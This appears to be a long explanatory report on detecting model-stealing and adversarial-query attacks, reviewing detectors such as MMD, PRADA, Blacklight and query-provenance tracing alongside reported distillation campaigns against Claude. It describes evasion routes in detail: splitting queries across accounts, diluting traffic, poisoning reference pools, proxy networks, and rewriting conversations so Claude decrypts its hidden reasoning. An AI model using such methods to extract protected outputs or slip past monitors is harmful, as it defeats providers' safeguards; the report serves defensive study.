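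| MeaeQ | Queries generated from Wikipedia text | Hate-speech data, news, and two sets of film reviews | 4 |
| BERT-API | Random words or natural text, both from Wikipedia | Film reviews, pairs of sentences, and two sets of questions | 8 |

For each pair, they put 80% of the harmless queries in the reference pool and kept the rest for testing. They then assembled 50 windows of 1,500 queries for each share of attack traffic, and repeated everything with three random seeds. They also gave PRADA, SEAT and other older detectors the same embeddings and set their thresholds from harmless traffic. The results below are averages over the fourteen pairs:

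| Detector | False positives | 5% attack traffic | 10% | 25% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

The Mahalanobis detector caught more of the most diluted attacks, but it also flagged one harmless window in seven. The adapted PRADA and SEAT did better than the originals partly because they could raise an alarm when a score was unusually high or unusually low, and a copier's text queries can be either more or less alike than normal. However, the new method's inventors built these adaptations, and someone trying to get the best out of PRADA might have done better.

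A threshold at the 95th percentile produced 0.3% false positives, although one would expect about 5%. When Liu and colleagues compared each window with only one reference batch, the rate was 5.3%. With five or more batches, it was between 0.3% and 1.1%, probably because the threshold comes from single comparisons, which vary more than the averages the detector tests against it. An operator could therefore lower the threshold and still have few false alarms. On five of the fourteen pairs, moving it to the 90th percentile raised detection at 5% attack traffic from 74.4% to 83.6% and false positives from zero to 1.6%.

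A service that handled 10 million queries a day would fill about 6,700 windows, so a 0.3% false alarm rate would mean about 20 false alarms a day even if nobody were copying. As with accounts, if copying is rare, many of the alarms will be false. An alarm on a pooled window also doesn't identify the copier, so someone still has to work out which accounts in the window are responsible.

The averages also hide a wide range across pairs, from 4% to 100% detection at 5% attack traffic. The detector always caught Model Leeching, whose template changes the text of every query in the same way. With one of the question datasets as the harmless traffic, it caught 86% of windows when the copier sent random words but only 4% when the copier sent natural Wikipedia text. At 10% attack traffic, detection was above 99% for twelve pairs but only 61% and 51% for the other two, where the copier sent natural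 Wikipedia text to a model that answers questions. The method detects an unusual mix of text rather than copying itself, so it works best against copiers whose queries are easy to tell from normal ones.

### Diluted attacks and smaller windows

A copier's queries become much harder to detect as their share of the traffic falls. If attack queries make up a share *r* of a window and the rest is ordinary traffic, the expected MMD² is *r*² times its value for a pure attack. The signal falls to a hundredth of that value when 10% of the window is attack traffic, and to a four-hundredth at 5%.

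Larger windows help because chance differences between harmless windows shrink roughly in proportion to the number of queries. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of window size on the same five pairs, which were easier than average. With 1,500 queries per window, the detector caught 74.4% of windows at 5% attack traffic and 93.6% at 10%. With 100 queries, it caught only 1.2% and 4.8%. Windows with at least 25% attack traffic were easy to catch at every size.

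But a larger window also takes longer to fill, and the copier gets answers in the meantime. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) classes MMD, PRADA and SEAT as detectors that inspect queries before the model answers, though a detector that needs 1,500 queries can't stop the first 1,499 answers. This matters little if the copier needs a million answers, but a few hundred can be enough to copy a small image classifier. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of model stealing, points out that detection can't protect a model on its own and can only alert the owner that someone is stealing the model or has already stolen it.

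Copiers can also split their queries among accounts. Most deployed defences analyse one account at a time, according to *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026). If a copier spreads 150,000 queries evenly across 1,000 accounts, each account sends 150 and never fills a window of 1,500. The provider could instead pool the traffic of all its customers, as Liu and colleagues propose. But if the service handles 100 million queries in the same period, the copier's share is 0.15%. The signal is then less than a thousandth of what it was at a 5% share, where the detector already missed about two windows in five. The provider would first need to group suspicious accounts, for example by payment details or timing, and then test each group as one window.

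Liu and colleagues also tested copiers who chose queries that looked more like ordinary traffic. The detector caught these copiers less often when attack queries made up 5% of traffic, but it still caught all of them at 10% or more. Their copies were also worse, because the queries that blended in best were not the most useful for training the student. These results are encouraging, but they come from one of the fourteen pairs, and the researchers acknowledge that a more determined copier might do better.

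### Contaminated reference traffic

The method relies on the provider having a pool of harmless past queries. A provider can't be sure of this. If someone was already copying the model when the provider collected the pool, the copier's queries are part of what the detector treats as normal. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding attack queries to the pool:

| Attack queries in the reference pool | False positives | Detection at 5% attack traffic | Detection at 10% |
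|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

(These figures come from a single random seed, so the top row differs slightly from the main results.)

With 1% contamination, the detector lost about half its ability to catch the most diluted attacks. With 5%, the windows that best matched the pool were those with 5% attack traffic, so the detector let nearly all of them through and flagged most of the clean ones. The same happened at 10%, where it missed every window with 10% attack traffic. It still caught all the pure attack windows at every level of contamination.

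The 1% case might be worse in practice than a sudden flood of alarms, which the provider would at least notice. False positives stayed at 1.1%, so the provider would have no sign that detection had weakened. If a provider updates its pool with recent traffic, a patient copier could also get its own queries into the pool. Liu and colleagues recommend starting from a trusted set of queries, controlling what enters the pool later, and regularly checking that recent harmless windows still match it.

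### From public datasets to real traffic

The false-positive rate is the result least likely to hold in a real service. In the study, the harmless queries in the pool and those in the test windows were random samples of the same dataset. Real traffic changes over time with school terms, news events and new products built on the API. Last month's queries may differ from today's even if every customer is honest, and the detector would respond to that difference too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem but had no sequence of real traffic to measure it on.

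Individual customers also differ from the average customer. Someone using a general chatbot's API to sort 1,500 film reviews, or a researcher running a standard benchmark, sends a window that looks nothing like the service's usual mix. Either could set off an alarm if the provider tested each account against everyone's past traffic. The study contained no harmless windows like these. PRADA's trouble with successive pictures of one road sign is a small example of what could happen. A provider could compare each account with its own history, but this wouldn't work for new accounts, and a copier could build up a history from the first day.

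The harmless traffic was also much less varied than a large provider's. In most pairs it came from a single task, such as judging film reviews, and only one pair used questions that people had actually asked a chatbot. Wikipedia text is easy to notice among film reviews, but it might hardly change the mix of a general-purpose model's traffic, which already includes encyclopedia articles, computer code and homework.

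The study's attacks also differ from those providers now seem to face. Twelve of the fourteen pairs involve copying a model with a narrow task, such as classifying reviews or answering reading-comprehension questions. None involves the reasoning, coding and tool use that, according to Anthropic, large campaigns have targeted, and a copier's programming prompts could closely resemble a software company's. The study also excludes conversations with more than one turn.

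In other respects, a real provider has more to work with. The detector used only the text of the queries, while a provider also has the time of each query, the payment details behind each account and the model's answers. A provider can also combine weak evidence over weeks, whereas the study judged each window separately. These advantages might make up for some of the difficulties, but an experiment on public datasets can't measure by how much. The experiment is good evidence that comparing whole windows works better on text than scoring single queries or looking for regular distances, but measuring how often the alarm would be right in a real service requires tests on real traffic.

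## What have providers found in real traffic?

Providers have found copying on a large scale, mainly by working out which accounts belong together. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million answers from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. US security agencies accused six companies in September. In October, Anthropic claimed to have cut the amount of data copiers collect by at least 90%. Nearly all the evidence for these claims is in logs that outsiders cannot read.

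### Three campaigns against Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, which all develop their own language models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so none of the three could have signed up as an ordinary customer. An "exchange" in the report's figures is presumably one prompt and its answer.

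| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts asked for |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, and interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, and the use and coordination of tools |

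MiniMax accounts for almost four-fifths of the total and DeepSeek for about 1%, but DeepSeek seems to have chosen its prompts well. In some, it asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces worked solutions that make good training data. In others, it had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which gives a developer ready-made rewards for reinforcement learning.

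Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours.

Google has also reported a campaign of over 100,000 prompts against its own models. That is closer in size to DeepSeek's campaign than to the other two, and the extra volume would be hardly noticeable in a large service's traffic.

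### Why limits on single accounts miss such campaigns

Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account, or fewer than seven a day if spread over a hundred days. A limit low enough to stop such an account would also stop many honest customers, since a programmer working with a coding agent can easily send more than that. An account with 670 queries would also not fill the 1,500-query window that Liu and colleagues used in their main tests.

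Some accounts were probably used far more than the average. Anthropic says that Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts. If that means fewer than 1,000, they averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, while the remaining accounts averaged fewer than 600. Moonshot also used several types of account and different routes to Claude, which made it harder to see that the accounts belonged to one operation.

The companies bought much of this access from proxy services, which resell access to Claude and other models. A proxy service runs a large network of fraudulent accounts and spreads its customers' requests across them, through both Anthropic's API and cloud companies that offer Claude. When Anthropic bans an account, another replaces it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and mixed the copiers' prompts with unrelated requests from other customers. This mixing lowers the copiers'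 share of the traffic, which weakens the signal that a window test relies on.

In one example Anthropic gives of the prompts it saw, the user tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to base its insights on real data and "complete and transparent reasoning". Any business might send that prompt. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. If 500 accounts each sent 100 variations, they would send 50,000 nearly identical prompts in total, even though no single account would stand out.

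To see this, the provider has to know which accounts to combine. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts shared payment methods, followed identical patterns and sent traffic in sync. Anthropic took this as a sign of "load balancing", in which a program divides work among many accounts to get more answers, keep going if one account fails, and avoid detection. The detectors in the public experiments had no such clues.

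### Linking the accounts to a company

Finding that accounts work together doesn't identify who controls them. Anthropic says it identified each company "with high confidence" from several kinds of evidence:

- IP addresses, the numbers that identify connections to the internet, which can link accounts to one another or to an organisation;
- request metadata, the information that accompanies a prompt, such as its time or the software that sent it;
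- "infrastructure indicators", presumably signs that the accounts relied on the same servers or software;
- in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

When a copier uses a proxy service, the provider may see only the proxy's IP address, so the address alone is weak evidence. Metadata seems to have been more useful. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and that metadata from Moonshot's campaign matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans.

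Anthropic has not published the metadata or named the companies that supported its findings, perhaps because copiers could learn from the details what to hide. Without them, readers can't judge how likely a mistaken match is. For example, a name in the metadata might be much stronger evidence if it came from a staff member's login than if a customer could type in anything.

Anthropic also has to infer the purpose of the traffic. A company might use Claude to grade answers so that it can train on the grades, or so that it can compare its own model with competitors. Its staff might also use Claude to do their jobs. US agencies later said that MiniMax had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development. This would break Anthropic's rules on access from China, but it isn't the same as training a model on Claude's output. If some of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges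 were of this kind, the number overstates the distillation. Anthropic says that the volume, structure and focus of the prompts differed from normal use, but it doesn't explain how it decided which exchanges to count, or how it excluded the unrelated requests that the proxy services had mixed in.

### The joint advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) published a joint warning about such copying, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). It names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu), as well as the three companies in Anthropic's report. It alleges that the six extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with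 the Chinese government's knowledge. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the advisory the US government's most detailed public account so far.

The quantities are plausible. If Claude's answers in the February report averaged 1,000 tokens, that report alone would account for about 16 billion.

The agencies describe similar proxy services, which they call "transfer stations", and add methods that Anthropic's February report doesn't mention. Companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They used programs that switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one, and they tested the quality of the answers to detect tampering by the provider.

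The agencies recommend that providers watch for three patterns of use:

| Pattern | Why it might reveal copying | Who else might show it |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use relative to the subscription | A team or program may be sharing a plan meant for one person | An enthusiastic programmer |
| Maximum use as soon as an account opens | A copier doesn't need time to learn the service | A business moving from another provider |
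| A volume of traffic typical of a large company | A small customer rarely needs so many answers | A start-up whose product has become popular |

(The explanations in the last two columns are not from the advisory.) These checks take few resources because the provider doesn't have to read any prompts. But they apply most directly to copiers who use each account heavily, and a copier with enough accounts can keep each one below the limit.

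The advisory's first recommendation is to detect and act on suspicious prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour, which includes monitoring these patterns. The agencies also want model companies, cloud companies and resellers to compare what they see. This would help with the proxy networks, since a campaign that is a small part of each company's traffic may be easier to recognise in the combined records. Their remaining recommendation is to slightly alter the answers given to suspected copiers, to make them less useful for training.

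### Problems with the advisory's dates

NSA, CISA and FBI say that "between late 2024 and mid-2025" DeepSeek distilled twelve listed US models to train its own V3 and R1. That can't be right as written, because two of the listed models came out later. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, so the original versions could not have learned from either model.

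There are innocent explanations. The agencies may have meant the whole series, since DeepSeek kept the names for later versions, including an updated R1 in May 2025 and V3.2 in December 2025. That would explain the names, but the stated period would still be wrong. The agencies may also have merged records from several campaigns into one list. The list has other signs of haste, such as "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", names OpenAI did not use, which may refer to the small versions of GPT-4.1.

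The section on the models Moonshot distilled includes GPT-oss-20b. OpenAI published that model's weights for anyone to download, so Moonshot could have run it on its own machines without a proxy or a fraudulent account. It doesn't belong in a list of models that a company could reach only by evading controls.

These errors make version 1.0 of the advisory unreliable as a record of which company copied which model and when, though they don't show that DeepSeek or Moonshot did nothing wrong. They also weaken any claim that distillation explains the original V3 and R1, since only copying done before their release could have contributed to them.

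The agencies' broadest claim is that distillation forms the "critical core" of these companies' development, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Anthropic similarly says that the rapid progress of these laboratories depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. But the number of answers a company collected doesn't show how much those answers improved its model. Measuring that would require training the model with and without the answers, or at least knowing what else went into its training.

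### Anthropic's defences in October 2026

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reported "early evidence" that new methods had reduced the data that copiers harvested by around 90 to 99%. The figure refers mainly to Claude's reasoning. *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the same result, with the number of extracted reasoning tokens "10 to 100 times lower" than before.

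Some of the new methods limit what customers can do with the reasoning. The API returns it as an encrypted "thinking block", which the customer's program can't read but sends back with the next message so that Claude can continue its reasoning. Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking* explains that copiers had found they could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by changing the conversation before the block. For instance, a copier might ask a hard question, receive the encrypted block, and then replace the original instructions with new ones designed to make Claude repeat its reasoning.

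The API now checks that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If they differ, it returns an error, or removes the block if the developer has chosen that option. The check applies to everyone using Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. For Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to API accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic saw the most abuse from new accounts.

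On several of these models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can reuse it. A copier whose account is closed can therefore no longer continue the harvested conversations from another account. According to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, Anthropic also stopped older models with weaker protections from reading the reasoning of newer ones.

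Honest developers have to adapt too, because many programs shorten long conversations by rewriting the earlier parts, and some add or remove tools partway through. Anthropic offers other ways to do both, and warns that removing the blocks can greatly increase the number of tokens Claude produces.

These restrictions work even if Anthropic has no idea who is copying. They are access controls rather than monitoring, but two other parts of the defence do depend on detecting copiers:

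- A classifier examines requests for attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes it as a two-stage system. (Such a design usually lets a cheap check clear most requests, so that a more careful one has to examine only the rest.) KultureGeek reports that teams inside and outside Anthropic tried to get past the filters, and that Anthropic then fixed the weaknesses they found.
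- Anthropic also links accounts through similar wording, payment methods and timing. It has banned tens of thousands of them, sometimes less than two hours after a campaign began. It limits the use of persistent offenders, and since 24 September it has charged for some requests that its filters block before Claude answers.

Two hours is fast for an investigation, but a copier may still collect a useful amount of data in that time. A network of 1,000 accounts, each sending one request a minute, could send 120,000 requests in two hours, nearly as many as the whole DeepSeek campaign. The copier would get much less from them if the classifier blocked most of the requests for reasoning.

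Anthropic puts the classifier's false positive rate below 0.1%. If this is a rate per request, a customer who sent 10,000 harmless requests could expect up to ten to be wrongly blocked, and might have to pay for some of them. The rate doesn't measure how many extraction attempts the classifier catches. On that point, The Straits Times quotes Anthropic comparing the system with its other filters and calling it "roughly as robust as those that prevent Claude from helping build bioweapons".

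### What the 90 to 99% figure measures

The range from 90 to 99% is wide, because copiers would get ten times as much data at 90% as at 99%. It is also Anthropic's own estimate. KultureGeek points out that it has not been independently audited and that it covers only reasoning extracted on Anthropic's platform. The copiers may have moved to other providers.

Copiers may also have become better at hiding. Anthropic can only count the extraction it recognises, so its figures could overstate the real fall if the new measures catch careless copiers but lead careful ones to hide better. As a hypothetical example, suppose copiers took 100 units of data before the measures, of which Anthropic recognised 90, and 50 units afterwards, of which it recognised 5. Anthropic would measure a fall of 94%, although the real fall was 50%. Anthropic may, however, have ways to estimate what it misses.

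Distillation may fall less than the extraction of reasoning does, because a copier can still train a student model on Claude's visible answers. These are less useful, but Anthropic can't hide them from paying customers. The Tribune also reports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot's service passed some of its own users' questions on to Claude. Such prompts would be hard to distinguish from normal traffic by their text, because they are real people's questions.

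The figure also combines the effects of several changes, so without separate results, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the improvement came from monitoring or from the limits on editing conversations and moving reasoning. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic does not know how long the defences will hold against new techniques. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, which is some evidence that it takes the problem seriously.

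### Who could check the claims

Each of the main claims rests on something that a provider observed, but goes further than the observation.

| Claim | What the provider could observe | What it had to infer | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of accounts belonged to coordinated campaigns | Shared payments, similar prompts, matching times | That the accounts had a common operator | Cloud companies and other providers that saw the same accounts |
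| Named companies ran the campaigns | Metadata, IP addresses, infrastructure | That the people behind the accounts were acting for their employer | The companies, or an investigator with the logs |
| The answers trained rival models | Prompts suited to training, and traffic that matched product plans | What happened to the answers afterwards | The companies, from their training records |
| New defences cut the harvest by 90 to 99% | Reasoning tokens in the extraction it recognised | The amount it failed to recognise | An auditor with access to Anthropic's logs |

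The claim that accounts were coordinated is probably the best supported, because many independent customers are unlikely to share payment methods and send variations of one prompt at the same times. The claim about training is the hardest to check from outside. A model might sound like Claude because its developer distilled Claude, or because its training data included web pages where people had posted Claude's answers.

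### Replies and objections

The Chinese government has rejected the American accusations. In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science and technology office, wrote a memo to federal agencies about the copying. He accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to avoid detection and "jailbreaking" models, or getting round their restrictions with carefully written prompts, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the allegation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. It said this before the September advisory, so its reply doesn't address the advisory's details. Z.ai, which Anthropic accused in October of distilling Claude's abilities while developing its GLM-5.3 model, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

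Some commentators are wary of how Washington uses such accusations. One, named Qian, told ASIS International, an association of security professionals, that these beliefs were shaping American policy "whether fully substantiated or not". Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because it competes with the accused companies and argues in its February report that the campaigns strengthen the case for US export controls on advanced chips. This is a reason to want outside confirmation of the logs, though it doesn't make them false.

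Fortune (2026) raised the problem of distinguishing copying from standard industry practice, and Anthropic itself describes distillation as widely used and legitimate when a company applies it to its own models. Anthropic said the three companies had acted "illicitly", citing breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions. The Hacker News (2026) instead wrote "illegally", although breaking a contract is not necessarily a crime.

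The word "attack" is also disputable. Anthropic applies it to covert, large-scale copying without the developer's permission. But a copier who sends ordinary prompts and saves the answers hasn't broken into anything, even if they opened the account under a false name. The word fits better when a copier edits a conversation to make Claude decrypt its reasoning, because that defeats a protection Anthropic added to keep the reasoning hidden.

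## Can monitoring catch a search for inputs that fool the model?

Monitoring can catch many such searches, because an attacker with black-box access usually has to send hundreds or thousands of slightly different versions of one input. In early tests on image classifiers, a detector that looked for these near-duplicates caught every attack. Such detectors have done much worse against attackers who adapted to them, and some wrongly flag successive frames from a security camera as an attack. They also can't catch an attacker who runs the search on another model.

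### Why the queries look alike

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 0.80 probability of showing a stop sign. The attacker brightens one pixel slightly, sends the picture again, and gets 0.79. Brightening a different pixel gives 0.81. So the attacker brightens the first pixel and darkens the second. After enough of these steps the label changes, although a person would still see a stop sign.

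Even a small CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers, so an attack that tested them one at a time would need 3,072 queries per step. More efficient attacks change all the numbers at random and estimate the best direction from several tries.

The attacker needs more queries if the service returns only a label. NES, one widely studied attack, then starts from a picture that already has the label the attacker wants and moves it towards the original. At each step it tries random variations and uses the share that keep the wrong label in place of the missing probability. Each step takes about 200 queries with the usual settings. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) needed 325,200 queries on average to fool a CIFAR-10 classifier this way. The boundary attack, which follows the border between two labels, needed 14,720.

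The queries have to be similar because the attacker wants a picture *x*′ that is close to the original *x*:

model's label for *x*′ = the wrong label, and ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ < ε

Here ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ is the distance between the pictures and ε is the largest change the attacker will accept, often 0.05 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) found that consecutive queries in an attack were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ImageNet photographs.

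An attacker who will accept any mistake doesn't need to search. Chen and colleagues point out that a classifier that is 92% accurate gets about one ordinary picture in 13 wrong. Sending 13 unrelated pictures looks like normal use.

### The parts of a stateful detector

Stateful detection compares each query with earlier ones, as PRADA does for copying. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) describe the parts that such detectors share. A feature extractor reduces each query to something that is easier to compare, and a store keeps the features of past queries. The detector then measures how similar a new query is to those in the store. If the similarity passes a threshold, the provider takes some action. Two early designs filled in these parts differently:

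| Part | Chen and colleagues, 2019 | Blacklight, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Features | An embedding of 256 numbers | 50 hashes of pixel segments |
| Store | One per account | One for all accounts |
| Similarity | Average distance to the 50 nearest earlier queries | Hashes shared with any one earlier query |
| Threshold | Low enough to flag only 0.1% of training images | More than 25 shared hashes |
| Action | Close the account | Refuse the query |

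Like SEAT, the 2019 design compares pictures using a network trained to give similar pictures nearby embeddings, even when one is a slightly rotated or brightened copy of the other. Comparing pixels directly would miss many of these copies, because a small rotation changes nearly every pixel.

Both attacks succeeded every time against this detector, but NES set off an average of 6,377 alarms and the boundary attack set off 288. Since each alarm closes an account, the attacker would need hundreds or thousands of accounts to make one adversarial example. The best adapted attack that Chen and colleagues could devise still set off 97 alarms.

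The boundary attack set off one alarm for every 51 queries. That is about as often as the design allows, since the detector needs 50 earlier queries for its comparison. If each alarm closes an account, the number of accounts an attacker needs therefore depends mainly on the number of queries. A later attack, SurFree, fools an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier with 167 queries on average, so it would need only about four accounts, which is a weak deterrent unless accounts are expensive to open.

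### Matching hashes in Blacklight

Blacklight uses hashes rather than a trained network. A hash function turns any data into a number that looks random. The same data always gives the same number, but the smallest change gives a completely different one. Hashing a whole picture would only find exact copies, so Blacklight rounds the pixel values and hashes short overlapping segments instead.

For example, take a "picture" of eight pixels with values from 0 to 255:

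- The first query is 12, 60, 130, 135, 210, 215, 90, 48.
- The second query is 14, 58, 133, 131, 207, 218, 93, 51.

Every value has changed, but dividing by 50 and dropping the remainder gives 0, 1, 2, 2, 4, 4, 1, 0 for the first and 0, 1, 2, 2, 4, 4, 1, 1 for the second. Only the last number differs. The detector now hashes every run of three numbers (the hashes here are invented):

| Segment | First query | Hash | Second query | Hash |
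|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 17 | 0, 1, 2 | 17 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 2 | 83 | 1, 2, 2 | 83 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 4 | 45 | 2, 2, 4 | 45 |
| 4 | 2, 4, 4 | 91 | 2, 4, 4 | 91 |
| 5 | 4, 4, 1 | 8 | 4, 4, 1 | 8 |
| 6 | 4, 1, 0 | 62 | 4, 1, 1 | 29 |

To save space, the monitor keeps only the three highest hashes from each query, which are 91, 83 and 62 for the first and 91, 83 and 45 for the second. Two of the three match, which is more than half, so the second query raises an alarm.

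The real system makes 3,053 segments from a CIFAR-10 picture, hashes them, and keeps 50 of the hashes. It mixes a secret random value into the hash function so that outsiders can't work out the hashes. Looking up hashes is fast, and a million queries take up about 2 gigabytes, so one store can cover every account. An attacker therefore gains nothing by splitting a search among accounts. The provider empties the store from time to time, for example once a day.

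Li, Shan and colleagues tested Blacklight in 2020 on classifiers for handwritten digits, road signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It detected all five attacks they tried, every time. Four of the attacks set off an alarm after two to seven queries on average, and Blacklight flagged at least 95% of their queries. The fifth, the boundary attack, took 19 to 48 queries to detect, and Blacklight flagged between 62% and 95% of its queries. When the system refused the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Fewer than 0.1% of harmless test images raised an alarm.

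The researchers also ran the same attacks against the 2019 design on CIFAR-10. The design flagged fewer than 2% of the attack queries, and attackers who continued from new accounts succeeded 78% to 100% of the time. But this comparison leaves out the cost of the accounts, which was the 2019 design's main obstacle to attackers.

Blacklight's figures are now mostly outdated. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that adaptive attackers later raised their success rate against such detectors from near 0% to 99% or more in some cases.

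### Catching more attacks means more false alarms

A provider could respond by loosening the threshold so that less similar queries also raise an alarm, but this flags more harmless queries too. Hooda and colleagues worked out limits on how well any detector can catch an attacker's queries without flagging harmless ones.

They start with a toy model, which is easiest to follow when each picture is a single number. Natural pictures lie near whole numbers, each near a different one. The detector rounds every query to the nearest whole number and flags it if an earlier query rounded to the same one. The attacker takes a natural picture and adds a random change drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation β. If α is the false positive rate, then:

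detection rate ≤ 1 − [2 − 2Φ(0.5 / β)] × (1 − α)

Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations, so the square bracket is the chance that the attacker's change is bigger than half a unit in either direction. Putting in some numbers gives these upper limits on detection:

| Typical size of the attacker's change (β) | Limit with 1% false positives | Limit with 10% false positives |
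|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 0.5 | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| 1.0 | 38.9% | 44.5% |

In this model, the size of the attacker's changes matters far more than how many false alarms the provider will tolerate.

The more general result covers any feature extractor that preserves distances roughly. Suppose it never multiplies the distance between two pictures by more than *K*ᵤ or less than *K*ₗ. Let *M* be the average distance between two natural pictures, α the chance that the detector treats two natural pictures as too similar, and δ the attacker's random change. Then:

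detection rate ≤ probability that ‖δ‖ ≤ (*K*ᵤ / *K*ₗ) × *M* / (1 − α)

Keeping false positives down to α means the threshold can be at most *K*ᵤ*M* / (1 − α). A detector with threshold τ can only catch changes no larger than τ / *K*ₗ. The proof combines these two bounds to get the formula. Lowering α makes the right-hand side smaller, which lowers the limit on detection.

The formula gives the direction of the trade-off better than its size. Attackers' changes are usually much smaller than the distance between two natural pictures, so the limit is often close to 100%, but a real detector may not get near it. Blacklight's hashes also break the assumption about distances. Hooda and colleagues therefore measured the trade-off for Blacklight and PIHA, another detector based on hashes, using up to a million pictures from each of two collections. Catching more attack queries always meant flagging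 more harmless ones. Larger changes made the trade-off worse for the defender, but they also gave the attacker a poorer estimate of which direction to change a picture in.

The α in the general formula applies to one pair of pictures, but a real detector compares each query with every picture in its store. If two unrelated pictures have a one-in-a-million chance of matching and the store holds a million pictures, a new harmless picture has about a 63% chance of matching at least one, assuming the matches are independent. A store that covers all accounts stops attackers from avoiding detection by splitting their queries across accounts, but it also makes false matches more likely for honest customers.

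### Tracing chains of related queries

Li, Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this trade-off by judging whole chains of queries. Their detector links each new query to the most similar earlier one, unless the two are too different. An attacker tries variations of one picture, moves to a better one, and tries again, so the attack's queries gradually form a large connected tree. Harmless queries mostly stay unconnected or form small clusters.

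The detector scores each cluster by adding up the similarities along its links. Two nearly identical holiday photos might have a similarity of 0.95, so their cluster scores 0.95. A chain of 200 attack queries, each with a similarity of only 0.3 to the one before, scores about 60. A detector that instead flagged any pair with a similarity above 0.5 would flag the holiday photos and miss the attack. A statistical test picks out clusters with unusually high scores, and a neural network then checks whether each cluster's shape looks like an attack.

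The researchers tried six attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CelebA-HQ, a collection of portraits of celebrities. With attack queries making up 1% of the traffic, the results averaged over all the tests were:

| Detector | Attack queries flagged | False positives | Queries before detection | Success of the strongest adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | 71% | 0.77% | 5 | 78% |
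| PIHA (not tested on MNIST) | 77% | 0.17% | 5 | 88% |
| Query provenance | 96% | 0.04% | 20 | 4% |

The extra 15 queries rarely matter because most attacks need hundreds. But on CIFAR-10, a few attacks finished within ten queries, and one adaptive attack succeeded 20% of the time.

The detector also raised fewer false alarms on video. When the researchers submitted the frames of 100 YouTube videos of people's faces, it wrongly flagged 0.23% of the frames, compared with 31.68% for Blacklight and 23.66% for PIHA.

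The researchers got these impressive results with a neural network trained on examples of the same attacks they used in the test. Without that network, the false positive rate in one set of tests rose to 5.29%, so the monitor's accuracy depends heavily on whether the network can detect attacks it wasn't trained on. If only one query in 10,000 belonged to an attack, about four alarms in five would be false even at the rates in the table.

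### Using the order of the model's scores

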